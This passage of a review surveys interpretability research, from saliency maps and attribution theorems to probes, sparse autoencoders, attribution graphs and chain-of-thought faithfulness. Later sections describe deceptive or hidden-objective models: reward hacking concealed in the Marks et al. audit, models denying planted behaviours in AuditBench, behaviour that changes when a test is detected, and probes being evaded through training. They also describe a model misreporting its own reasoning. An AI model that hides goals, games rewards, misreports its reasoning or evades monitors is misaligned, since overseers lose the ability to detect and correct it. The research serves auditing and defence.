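A study of COVID-19 detection provides stronger evidence because nobody planted the faults. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks in the same way as recently published systems with high reported accuracy on chest X-rays. The 408 positive examples came from journal figures and websites, and the 112,120 negative examples came from a single American hospital. A network could therefore use any consistent difference between the two sources to tell positive from negative examples. Researchers call this shortcut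 learning.

The networks performed well on new images from the same sources, but lost half of their predictive performance on images from Spain. DeGrave and colleagues then used three kinds of evidence to find out why:

- *Saliency maps* sometimes highlighted the lungs, but often highlighted the letters that mark the left or right side of the body, as well as arrows and the edges of the image.
- *Generated counterfactuals* came from a network trained to make negative images look positive and vice versa. It changed the lungs, as a radiologist would expect, but it also frequently added or removed the letters.
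- *Edited images* tested the suspicion directly. Swapping the letters between a positive and a negative image changed the predictions significantly more than swapping random patches of the same size.

The test on Spanish images showed that something was wrong, the explanations suggested what it was, and the edits confirmed it. Explanations also helped with faults that testing on outside data could miss. For example, the patient's position differed between positive and negative images in both datasets, so a network that relied on position would seem to work on both.

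*Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) observes that the maps showed reliance on the letters in exactly the same way as reliance on cloudy lungs. Only someone who knew that the letters are medically irrelevant could tell that relying on them was a fault.

Researchers can also look for shortcuts in the data without explaining any diagnostic model. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* uses networks that each detect a single technical property, such as sharpness or contrast, and checks whether that property alone separates positive from negative X-rays. It did in COVIDx, an early public dataset assembled by computer scientists, but not in three datasets curated by medical professionals. This method finds only shortcuts that researchers think to test for.

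Examining attribution maps one by one is slow and can miss rare shortcuts. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) describes SpRAy, a method that groups large numbers of maps to reveal distinct strategies. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) adds up attributions over recognisable parts of images, and detected shortcuts present in only a small fraction of the images. *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes, 2026) uses language models to describe the audio segments behind a classifier's decisions and list the recurring themes, which a person then checks.

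### Do the maps depend on the model?

An explanation's faithfulness to the model's computation is hard to test because, as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out, there is normally no correct attribution to compare it against. Researchers instead change something whose effect they know and check whether the explanation changes accordingly.

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested whether saliency maps depend on what a network has learned. One test replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output backwards. The other trained a network on randomly shuffled labels, so that it could only memorise its training images. A faithful map should change a great deal in both cases.

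Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed. Guided backpropagation failed because its maps stayed almost the same even when every weight was random. Those maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines objects without learning from data. Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. The positive and negative signs became unrelated to the original ones almost as soon as the last layers were random, but the outline of the bird in one test photograph remained visible. Someone judging the map by eye could have taken it for a sensible explanation even though the network's weights were random.

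Passing these checks shows only that a map depends on the model, which is not enough to make it faithful. Failing them may not be conclusive either. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the outcome depends on the task. If a photograph contains one object, the maps of a trained network and a random one may both highlight it. When the paper tested images with two objects, only one of which determined the label, guided backpropagation highlighted the right object for the trained network and passed. This is a good reason not to discard the method because of the 2018 tests alone, but it does not make the method safe for ordinary photographs, where its maps persisted even after every weight was randomized.

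### Faults that the tester does not know about

A safety engineer usually does not know what fault to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) recreated this situation in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. In one task, a network estimated a child's stage of bone development from a hand X-ray. They added a hospital tag to every training image of a child who had not reached puberty, so that the network could learn the tag instead of the bones. In other versions they added stripes or blurred the background. They counted a network as faulty only if adding one of these signals to a clean image changed its answer to the class linked to that signal more than 85 per cent of the time, and as sound only if this happened less than 10 per cent of the time.

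The table gives their results for the hospital tag. The scores measure how similar two maps are, where 1 means identical, 0.5 to 0.7 moderately similar, and 0.2 to 0.4 weakly similar.

| Comparison | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty network on tagged images, against an ideal map showing only the tag | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
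| Faulty against sound network, both on images without a tag | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Sound network on tagged images, against the ideal map | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |

The first row shows that the maps highlighted the tag fairly well when the network relied on it and the tag was in the image. But the last row is not much lower, which means the maps also tended to highlight the tag when the network ignored it. An engineer who saw a highlighted tag therefore could not safely conclude that the network was faulty. All the methods struggled with the blurred background, even when the tester knew about the blur.

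Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps do not reveal an unknown fault. The middle row supports this less directly than they suggest, because by their own scale three of the four methods produced maps that differed considerably between the faulty and sound networks, even without a tag in the image. However, an engineer normally has no sound copy of the network for comparison, and a difference between two maps would not show that a missing tag was the cause. In their accompanying study of 200 people, participants who did not know what to look for did not clearly reject faulty models with any of the explanations tested.

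*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) defends some of these methods by measuring how much their explanations of faulty models differ from their explanations of sound ones. If the explanations differ, they contain information about the fault, even if a person cannot see it. The measure is useful for comparing explanation methods in the laboratory, where both kinds of model exist.

More recent tests also use planted faults. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes a network that learned to recognise sheep by an artificial patch added to their pictures. When the network misclassified an image without the patch, Grad-CAM could not reveal this reliance on the patch, but the paper's own method, which traces a prediction to regions of the training images, did.

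*Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a textbook, reports a demonstration with a different outcome. A network learned that a small white square in the top-left corner meant "car". On images with the square, the brightest point was in that corner in 96 per cent of plain saliency maps and 100 per cent of Grad-CAM maps. On images without it, the figures were 56 and 92 per cent, presumably because the network treated an empty corner as a sign that the picture did not show a car. Someone who kept seeing a bright spot in an empty corner would have a reason to investigate, so the maps can sometimes help expose a shortcut even when it is absent from the image. The textbook warns that this works only if somebody thinks to check.

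*Feature salience* (2026) used watermarks and changes in lightness to test explanations, and concluded that explanations mostly reflect how much a feature stands out rather than how much information it provides about the answer. This would explain the false alarms in the 2022 study, since a hospital tag stands out whether or not a network uses it.

### When methods disagree

In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation methods at work. Of these, 22 almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen them disagree. One had two explanations that disagreed about whether a bankruptcy counted for or against refusing a loan.

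Krishna and colleagues measure disagreement in several ways. The simplest is the proportion of top features that two explanations share. If one explanation lists debts, income and postcode, and the other lists debts, missed payments and income, the agreement is two-thirds. If shared features must also have the same position in both lists, only debts count and the agreement is one-third. Krishna and colleagues compared six methods on four datasets and found frequent disagreement. In 86 per cent of the responses to a separate survey of 24 data scientists, the respondents either chose between explanations arbitrarily, for example by picking a favourite method, or did not know how to choose.

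Two explanations can disagree without either being wrong. For the loan model above, the plain gradients of 0.40 and 0.30 describe the effect of small changes, while the shares of 0.30 and 0.20 divide up the whole difference from a baseline. But a user who does not know this may choose whichever explanation looks better. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that different methods agree about them. This removes the need to choose, but it does not show that the agreed explanation is faithful.

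People who want an unfair model to appear fair can also manipulate its explanations.

### What an attribution cannot settle

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that some of these failures are unavoidable. Their main theorem applies to methods that are both *complete* and *linear*, such as SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is complete if its shares add up to the difference between the output and the average output on a baseline. It is linear if, whenever a model just adds up separate functions of each feature, each feature's share depends only on that feature's own function.

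Suppose an applicant wants to know whether a slightly higher income would raise or lower her chance of approval. The model uses only income, and outputs 0.20 at a baseline of $20,000 and 0.60 at her income of $50,000. Completeness requires income's share to be 0.40, the difference between the two outputs. But the model's output might still be rising at $50,000, or it might have peaked at $45,000 and be falling. The share is the same in both cases, so she cannot use it to tell whether a slightly higher income would help.

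The theorem generalises this. Take any rule that converts a share into a verdict, such as "positive means that raising the feature will help". Its sensitivity and specificity are the probabilities that it gives the right verdict in each of the two cases, for the least favourable model. The theorem states that they add up to at most 1, which is also what a coin toss achieves. It has two assumptions:

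- The baseline includes values outside the small range that the user is asking about, and the feature can vary continuously there.
- The class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour inside that range with simple straight-line pieces outside it.

Neural networks of reasonable size satisfy the second assumption. Linear models do not, and for them the attributions do answer the question correctly.

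A worst case over all possible models might never occur in practice, so Bilodeau and colleagues also tested ordinary trained networks. They used five tabular datasets and three image datasets, with ten networks for each. They changed one feature at a time by up to a tenth of its range and checked whether the attribution would have predicted the change in the network's output. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to chance in almost every experiment. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but every method was close to chance on images. This is less worrying than it sounds, because each feature was a single pixel and a watermark covers many.

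SHAP was designed to divide up the difference between this prediction and an average one, and 0.40 is the right answer to that question. Its defenders can fairly defend the mathematics on these grounds, but users can still be misled if they read the shares as predictions about what would happen if something changed. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that took Shapley values close to zero to mean that certain eligibility rules had no effect on the results.

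Another reply is to test the methods on models for which the right answer is known. Ribeiro and colleagues trained simple classifiers of product reviews that used at most ten words for any review. On average, LIME's explanations recovered more than 90 per cent of these words. LIME can therefore identify most of the words a simple model uses, but this result does not show how well it works for a large neural network.

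A test on a language model gave weaker results. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compared SHAP values for 116 features of a language model's internal activity with the effect of changing each feature. The correlation between estimated and actual importance was about 0.26 to 0.28, where 1 would be perfect. SHAP gave no statistically reliable indication of whether a feature pushed the output up or down. A simple linear classifier's own weights were a better guide to direction, with a correlation of 0.41.

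Explaining a decision by groups of features instead of single features may help. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that when features are correlated, assigning each one a share of the prediction can fail even for very simple functions, but assigning shares to groups can succeed. A group of pixels that forms a watermark is also closer to what a person wants to know about than a single pixel is.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know, then testing the model directly by changing the input and running it again. If the output cannot change faster than the feature, five random trials are enough to detect a change of 0.01 with 92 per cent probability when the feature moves by up to 0.05. Checking ten features together to a similar standard takes about 20,000 trials, and the number grows exponentially as features are added. For a whole image, somebody therefore has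 to choose a few features to test. Even a weakly informative attribution could help with that choice, provided the tester then changes those features and checks how the output responds.

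## Analysing the internal workings of neural networks

Attribution methods relate a network's output to its input. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study what the network represents at each stage in between and what it computes from those representations. They test their hypotheses by changing the network's internal activity and checking whether the output changes as they predicted.

OpenAI's *Introducing Activation Atlases* gives an early example from image recognition. Researchers mapped the activity inside a network that distinguished frying pans from woks. The network used shape, but the map suggested that it also treated noodles as evidence of a wok. Adding noodles to the corner of an image fooled the network 45 per cent of the time. The researchers did not need to suspect noodles beforehand, whereas the attribution maps in the hospital-tag experiment were of little help to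 people who did not know what to look for.

### Activations, features and superposition

An *activation* is the number that a unit produces for a particular input. In a language model, each token has a list of several thousand activations, called the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. The additions come from attention heads, which move information between tokens, and from blocks of neurons. A *feature* is a property that the network represents in its activations, such as a text being in French. A *circuit* is a set of connected units or features that together perform a task, as in OpenAI's weight-sparse models.

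Many neurons respond to several seemingly unrelated things, which makes a network much harder to analyse than if each neuron stood for one feature. The leading explanation for these *polysemantic* neurons has been *superposition*, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by assigning each feature a combination of neurons. The blog Astral Codex Ten illustrates the idea with three neurons. Neurons 1 and 2 firing together might mean "cat", 1 and 3 "chair", and 2 and 3 "bread". Three neurons have only three pairs, but 100 neurons have 4,950. The scheme works only if features rarely occur together, because a text about a cat on a chair would activate all three neurons, and therefore "bread" as well.

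Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* describes an experiment in which Anthropic researchers studied a tiny network that had to represent 400 features with 30 neurons. When many features were present at once, the network represented 30 features with one neuron each and ignored the other 370. As the features became rarer, it began to encode several in the same neurons.

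Researchers usually describe features as directions. If a layer has 4,000 activations, its state is a point in a 4,000-dimensional space, and "French" might be one direction. Only 4,000 directions can be exactly at right angles to one another, but far more can be nearly so, and small overlaps cause little confusion. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that neurons could also be polysemantic in a network that doesn't pack in more features than it has neurons. The network might have fewer features than neurons, with directions that do not line up with individual neurons.

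### Linear probes

A linear probe is a small classifier that looks for one property in a model's activations. Suppose a developer wants to detect harmful requests. She runs the model on labelled examples, records the activations h at some layer, and trains weights w and a constant b so that

p = 1/(1 + e^(−(w·h + b)))

is close to 1 for the harmful examples and 0 for the others. The model itself does not change.

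An even simpler probe uses averages instead of training. If three neurons average (0.8, 0, 0.35) on harmful requests and (0.2, 0, 0.35) on harmless ones, the difference is (0.6, 0, 0). Multiplying each number in this difference by the matching activation for a new request, say (0.7, 0.4, 0.3), and adding the results gives a score of 0.42. The harmful and harmless averages score 0.48 and 0.12, so the probe flags the new request because its score is above the halfway point of 0.30. This takes almost no extra computation because the model has already computed the activations, which makes probes attractive as monitors. Some companies already use them in commercial products.

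A successful probe shows that the activations contain information about a property, but the model may not use that information. The probe's accuracy also depends on its training examples. Astral Codex Ten notes that a probe for cats trained on biology texts may miss references to cats as pets or metaphors. This problem is worse for deception because developers can easily collect stories about lying but have few confirmed cases of a model deceiving its users. The model's activations may differ between the two.

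Probes can also stop working if developers train the model to avoid triggering them. If information about cats helps the model predict text, penalising the direction that the probe reads can move that information to another direction without removing it. This is an example of the optimisation on internal readings that Amodei warns against.

### The base-rate problem

In 2025 Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested probes for deception on Llama 3.3 70B, a language model from Meta. When they set the threshold so that 1 per cent of ordinary chat responses triggered an alarm, the probe caught 95 to 99 per cent of the deceptive responses in their tests. As with anomaly detectors, though, the number of false alarms depends on how rare deception is.

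Suppose a service receives a million requests a day, of which 100 are harmful, and its probe detects 95 per cent of harmful requests with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Harmless | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| Total | 10,094 | 989,906 | 1,000,000 |

Only about 1 alarm in 106 is real. If the service blocked every flagged request, it would refuse nearly 10,000 legitimate users to stop 95 harmful requests. For half of the alarms to be real at the same detection rate, the false-alarm rate would have to fall roughly a hundredfold, to about 0.0095 per cent.

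The probe is still useful for choosing which requests to examine more closely. The service could send the 10,094 flagged requests to a slower and more expensive classifier. If that classifier had the same error rates and its mistakes were independent of the probe's, it would pass on about 90 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones, few enough for people to read. Assuming independence is optimistic, because both may well misclassify a chemistry student's question that resembles a harmful request.

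### Sparse autoencoders

A developer has to decide what a probe should look for. Sparse autoencoders are meant to produce a list of features without being told what they are. The program takes an activation vector h and rewrites it as a much longer list f, in which nearly all the numbers are zero, then tries to reconstruct h from the list:

f = max(0, Wh + b) and ĥ = Vf + c.

Each column of V is a direction in the model's activations, and the matching number in f gives the strength of that feature. Training adjusts W, V, b and c to minimise

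‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ fᵢ,

the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the total strength of the active features. Suppose λ is 0.05. A reconstruction with an error of 0.10 and a total strength of 2.0 has a loss of 0.20. One with a smaller error of 0.04 and a total strength of 3.5 has a loss of 0.215, so training prefers the less accurate but sparser version. The columns of V need a fixed length, because otherwise training could avoid the penalty by shrinking f and enlarging V. Some later versions drop the penalty and simply keep a fixed number of the strongest features.

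In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) applied the method to a one-layer language model with 512 neurons and extracted thousands of features, many with a recognisable meaning. In 2024, Anthropic researchers described applying the same approach to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, in the Transformer Circuits Thread. The largest dictionary had 34 million features, including some related to deception and dangerous knowledge. The researchers warned against reading too much into these features, since a model can represent lying without lying.

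Later work made the features look less reliable. According to Astral Codex Ten, a feature that seemed to mean "God" might also activate on any vaguely awe-inspiring text. Paulo and Belrose reported in 2025 that two large autoencoders trained on the same layer of the same model from different random starting points shared only about 30 per cent of their features. At least some of these features therefore reflect the autoencoder rather than the model.

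Reconstructions also leave out some information. In 2024 OpenAI replaced some of GPT-4's activations with the reconstructions of an autoencoder that had 16 million features. The resulting model predicted text about as well as one trained with a tenth of GPT-4's computing power. Predictions improve slowly as computing power grows, so this doesn't mean that nine-tenths of GPT-4's abilities were missing. But rare or subtle behaviour may depend on what the features leave out.

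Researchers have applied an equivalent of the random-weights test for saliency maps to autoencoders, by training them on language models with random weights. The usual summary scores for interpretability were often too crude to show whether features came from learned computation, but closer inspection found features that only a trained model had.

### Patching and steering

Probes and autoencoders produce hypotheses about what activations represent. Activation patching tests whether a given activation affects the output:

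1. Run the model on two prompts that differ in one respect, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and "The Colosseum is in the city of".
2. Record the activations on the Eiffel Tower prompt.
3. Run the Colosseum prompt again, but replace one activation with the recorded one.
4. Measure how far the output moves from "Rome" towards "Paris".

If the score for "Paris" minus the score for "Rome" is 5 on the Eiffel Tower prompt, −5 on the Colosseum prompt and 3 after the replacement, the patch has restored 8 points of the 10-point difference between the prompts, or 80 per cent. Researchers repeat this for each layer and token to find where the model stores the relevant information.

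In 2022, Wang and colleagues used patching and related tests to study how GPT-2 small, an early language model, completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They identified a circuit of 26 attention heads. Some of these heads copy the correct name to the end of the sentence, but when the researchers disabled them, other heads did much of the copying instead. A developer who disabled one unit and saw no change could therefore wrongly conclude that the model did not use it.

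Steering changes a model's behaviour by adding a direction to its activations. If v is the direction for a feature, the developer replaces the activations h with h + αv, where α sets the strength. In the Claude 3 Sonnet work, Anthropic raised a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge to ten times its normal maximum, and the model described itself as the bridge. This shows that the feature can cause such behaviour, but it is weaker evidence of what the feature does at normal strength, because the feature never reaches this level in ordinary use.

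Subtracting a direction can be useful in safety tests. Anthropic has suppressed a model's representation of being tested to see whether the model then behaves worse. If it does, some of its good behaviour depended on detecting the test, which would be very hard to establish from its answers alone.

### Attribution graphs

Most patching experiments test one suspected cause at a time, while attribution graphs are meant to show the whole chain of features behind one output. Anthropic introduced attribution graphs in March 2025, in two papers whose first authors were Emmanuel Ameisen and Jack Lindsey.

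The researchers first trained a *transcoder*, which resembles a sparse autoencoder but predicts a block of neurons' output from its input. Its features can then replace the neurons. For a given prompt, they recorded which features were active, fixed the attention patterns (how much each attention head draws from each position), and added error terms to account for the difference between the transcoder and the real model. With the attention patterns and error terms fixed, each feature's effect on another is its activation multiplied by the weights that connect them. The strongest effects form a graph from the words of the prompt to the output.

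One graph covered a prompt that asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The features for "Dallas" activated features for "Texas", which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". To test this, the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features in the original model, and its answer changed to "Sacramento". The model had evidently identified the state and used it as an intermediate step. Attribution over the words of the prompt could not support this conclusion.

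The Anthropic researchers reported that graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even these graphs captured only a small part of what the model did. A graph for a prompt of a few dozen words took a person several hours to understand. For a smaller test model, the transcoder without its error terms predicted the same next token as the original roughly half the time. The graphs also treat attention patterns as fixed, so they do not explain why a head attended to one word instead of another. At this level of coverage, a developer might use a graph to investigate a suspicious output, but nobody could use graphs to check every output of a deployed system.

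### Do these methods find faults that simpler ones miss?

Amodei's example of a successful investigation comes from *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, which Samuel Marks and colleagues published in March 2025. They trained a language model on synthetic documents describing 52 quirks of the reward models used in training, most of them made up, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes. They then trained it to exploit some of the quirks. The model also exploited quirks it had seen only in the documents, which suggests that it had learned a general goal of getting high scores from reward models. Further training made it conceal this goal.

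Four teams investigated the model without knowing the goal. The three teams that had its weights and training data found the goal, using sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data and adversarial prompts. The fourth team could only send the model prompts and did not find it. Access to the weights and training data clearly helped, but the training data may have mattered more than the interpretability tools, because any team that found the synthetic documents would have had a very good lead. An outside auditor of a commercial model would usually have neither the weights nor the training data.

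Google DeepMind's interpretability team ran a more direct comparison and published its negative results the same month. The team tried to detect harmful requests to a language model, including requests disguised in ways that did not appear in the training examples. An ordinary linear probe on the activations was nearly perfect, even on the disguised requests. Probes that used only a few autoencoder features could fit the training examples but did noticeably worse on the disguised requests. Training the autoencoder on chat data closed only about half the gap. The team decided to give sparse autoencoder research a lower priority.

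Other comparisons published that year had similar results. Kantamneni and colleagues tested autoencoder features on 113 classification datasets under difficult conditions, including scarce data, wrong labels and distribution shift. The features sometimes did better than ordinary probes on individual datasets but gave no consistent advantage. On AxBench, a benchmark from Stanford University for detecting and steering concepts, sparse autoencoders did worse than simple baselines, and prompting was the best way to steer the model. *Methodological disaster zone*, a commentary published by Stanford, cites this result alongside a broader criticism that advanced interpretability methods are often no better than simple data analysis.

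Given these results, a developer who already knows what she wants to detect and has labelled examples should probably train a probe rather than use an autoencoder. But feature dictionaries were originally built to find faults that nobody had thought to label, and a comparison on known concepts does not test how well they do that.

*AuditBench*, a 2026 benchmark, contains 56 language models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or secretly favouring a country. The models deny these behaviours when asked. An AI agent investigated them with different sets of tools. Tools that examined the models' internals sometimes helped, but the agent did best with tools that generated varied prompts and looked only at the answers. Some tools that worked well by themselves did not help the agent at all, so part of the difficulty may be using the evidence rather than obtaining it.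 The case for explainable AI depends on evidence of this kind, which so far favours testing. However, the hidden behaviours were planted, and a model that could recognise an audit might be harder to catch by prompting.

*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* defends the goal of understanding networks fully. It argues that although less ambitious methods may be more useful immediately, knowing the mechanism makes it much easier to work out what is happening when something looks strange. This is plausible, but it doesn't yet give a hospital or a software company a reason to pay for the tools.

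### Are single neurons readable after all?

Researchers developed sparse autoencoders because they thought neurons were too tangled to study directly. On 15 October 2026, Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this was largely a mistake. Cammarata works at Goodfire, a company that develops interpretability tools, and helped produce some of the evidence he now rejects.

The most famous polysemantic neuron, in the image network InceptionV1, responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks that it detects a V shape. According to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, it also responds to the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, while round shapes inhibit it. He also re-examined a circuit that he and Chris Olah, now at Anthropic, had presented as an example of superposition. The circuit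 seemed to store a car feature in a set of dog neurons so that later neurons could read it back. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination, and he knows of no other published circuit with the right structure for superposition.

He attributes most remaining cases to what he calls recursive generalisation. One neuron in a language model at first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the final neuron might think its meanings were unrelated. thezvi quotes another example in *I Can See Everything*, a neuron that responded to words beginning with "pr", to strings of encoded web addresses and to some Bengali. The addresses, once decoded, and the Bengali, once translated, also contained "pr" words.

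In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, Cammarata estimates that about 90 per cent of "neuron poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) have one main function. About 7 per cent have two related functions, and he does not yet understand 2 to 4 per cent. His 2023 project at OpenAI found only about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable, but the two estimates used different models, tools and criteria, and thezvi warns against treating the difference as a like-for-like improvement. A fairer comparison uses GPT-2 XL, the model from the 2023 project, in which Hindustan Times reports that about 70 per cent of 500 randomly chosen neurons now appear to have one main meaning. The sampling error on that figure is only about four percentage points either way, so the main uncertainty is what counts as one meaning.

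Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the essay's definition is too loose. He also called the work "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*. The looseness is a problem because an inventive reader can find a common theme in almost any list. Cammarata himself says that the percentage depends on where one sets the thresholds, and he calls the essay a working hypothesis. Testing whether a description predicts activations that its author has not seen would settle the matter.

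Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, carried out tests of this kind at Goodfire on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of many separate groups of neurons, called experts. They report three main results:

- Setting the weakest 92.2 per cent of expert-neuron activations to zero raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9 per cent.
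- Most neurons had a single role, or one role with far more effect than the others.
- With a written description of a neuron, a judge model could distinguish text that activated it from random text with 95 per cent accuracy.

The descriptions also helped to write text that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens, which is good evidence that they do more than fit a few examples. The 95 per cent figure is less impressive for neurons that rarely fire, because of the base-rate problem. Tigges and colleagues also accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

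testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, objects that such results depend on the texts used. The post asks for tests on jailbreaks, gibberish and patterns that a model must learn from the prompt itself. This is a fair demand for safety purposes, because developers most need explanations when a model meets something unusual. The 2.9 per cent loss has a similar weakness. It is an average, and a behaviour that affected one token in a million could disappear without changing it noticeably.

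inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the sparsity test on 23 open models. The post measures how many of the most active neurons a model must keep for each token so that its loss rises by no more than 2.9 per cent. The table gives the results for four families of dense models, which use all their neurons for every token.

| Family | Model sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
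|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

Larger models need a smaller share of their neurons to account for one token, and in Gemma 3 the share falls from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent. But the number of neurons someone would have to read keeps rising, and that number seems more relevant to safety than the share. For Goodfire's own model, inneratom-ai found that the share of neurons kept rises from about 8 to about 18 per cent when the count includes a group of always-active neurons. The post, which appeared on 28 November, covers only sparsity, and a study of the claim that 90 per cent of poles have one main job was still to come.

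*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), by researchers in Anthropic's fellowship programme, offers some independent support. It examines both what activates each neuron and what the neuron contributes to the model's output. One neuron in a Llama model adds the name "John" both for a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper and for the Gospel writer John, so its contribution is the same even though the inputs look unrelated. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled. This is a narrower claim than saying each neuron has one meaning, because a neuron could still contribute different concepts on different occasions.

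*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap's second post, tests whether readable neurons are useful. Chosen neurons detected harmful text better than keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered behaviour about as well as trained methods, and they helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in models that had received further training. Shone and Dunlap also examined models that had been through "unlearning", which is supposed to remove hazardous knowledge. Most of the unlearning methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead. Such a model would look safe in an ordinary test because it no longer answers dangerous questions, but someone with access to the weights might be able to recover the answers.

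### What partial understanding can guarantee

Nanda doubts that understanding neurons separately can guarantee a complete picture, even if Cammarata is right about most of them. In a deliberately silly example from Hindustan Times, a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks. A million neurons form about 500 billion pairs, and labelling each neuron does not explain what the pairs do. The 2 to 4 per cent of poles that Cammarata does not understand would amount to 20,000 to 40,000 in every million.

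How much this matters depends on the claim a developer wants to make. She can show that a model has a particular fault by finding just one circuit and confirming it by intervention, but to show that a model has no mechanism for deceiving people, she has to rule out every place where one might be, including the parts her tools cannot read. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* quotes Olah's worry that much of a network may be "effectively unobservable dark matter". Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center puts current understanding of the leading models' inner workings at less than 0.01 per cent, according to *Media Monitor* (2026). His figure does not directly contradict Cammarata's 90 per cent, because one can label most of a machine's parts and still understand very little of what they do together.

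Cammarata replies that understanding accumulates. Each neuron that researchers explain limits what its neighbours could be doing, so mapping a whole network may be easier than extracting one vague concept such as deception. In the extracts that thezvi quotes, Cammarata calls the strongest version of this idea highly speculative. It might be true of an ordinary network, but it is less reassuring if training has favoured behaviour that is hard to detect. Commercial interest is another reason for caution. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI and Goodfire discussed an acquisition or partnership, and that Altman was particularly interested in Cammarata's work.

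Monitoring would be easier if the important information passed through one place. In July 2026 Gurnee and colleagues proposed that language models have a shared workspace of internal representations that they can put into words. A model's output may reveal little of what it represents internally. Mint's *The search for consciousness inside LLMs* describes an experiment in which researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and "introspect deeply" at the same time. It wrote only the five numbers, while the researchers watched the activity in its layers. A monitor that could read such a workspace might detect a plan that never appears in the output. It would miss any computation that bypasses the workspace, and a model that can put a representation into words may still report it inaccurately when asked.

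## Language models' written accounts of their own reasoning

Anyone with access to a language model's chain of thought can read it without probes or feature dictionaries, so many researchers treat it as an explanation. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that almost a quarter of recent papers that used chains of thought also presented them as a way to make models interpretable. Among 42 papers on medical AI, the share was 38 per cent. How much such text reveals about a model's reasoning depends on when the model wrote it and whether the model needed it to reach its answer.

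### Before the answer and after it

Suppose the bank uses a language model to assess loans. The model might write several paragraphs about an applicant's debts before refusing her. This text is a chain of thought, and it can affect the decision because the model predicts each token from all the text before it. The model might instead refuse her at once and give reasons when a clerk asks. Those reasons are a justification, which comes too late to affect the decision.

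A model's justification for its answer may still be true, but training does not ensure this. The model writes the kind of explanation that usually follows such a question, and developers have rewarded it for answers that people like. Using attribution graphs, Anthropic researchers found that Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 along two parallel paths, one for the rough size of the sum and one for its last digit. When they asked how it had reached 95, it described the standard method of carrying the one.

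A chain of thought can mislead too. The bank's model might settle on a refusal as soon as it processes the postcode, then write three paragraphs about debts. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) distinguishes three ways reasoning can be unfaithful, and no single test detects them all.

| What goes wrong | Test | Sign of a problem |
|---|---|---|
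| The model settles on an answer, then writes a plausible case for it | Insert a cue that changes the answer | The reasoning does not mention the cue |
| Writing gives the model room to compute, but the words do not express the computation | Alter or remove steps | The answer is as good as before |
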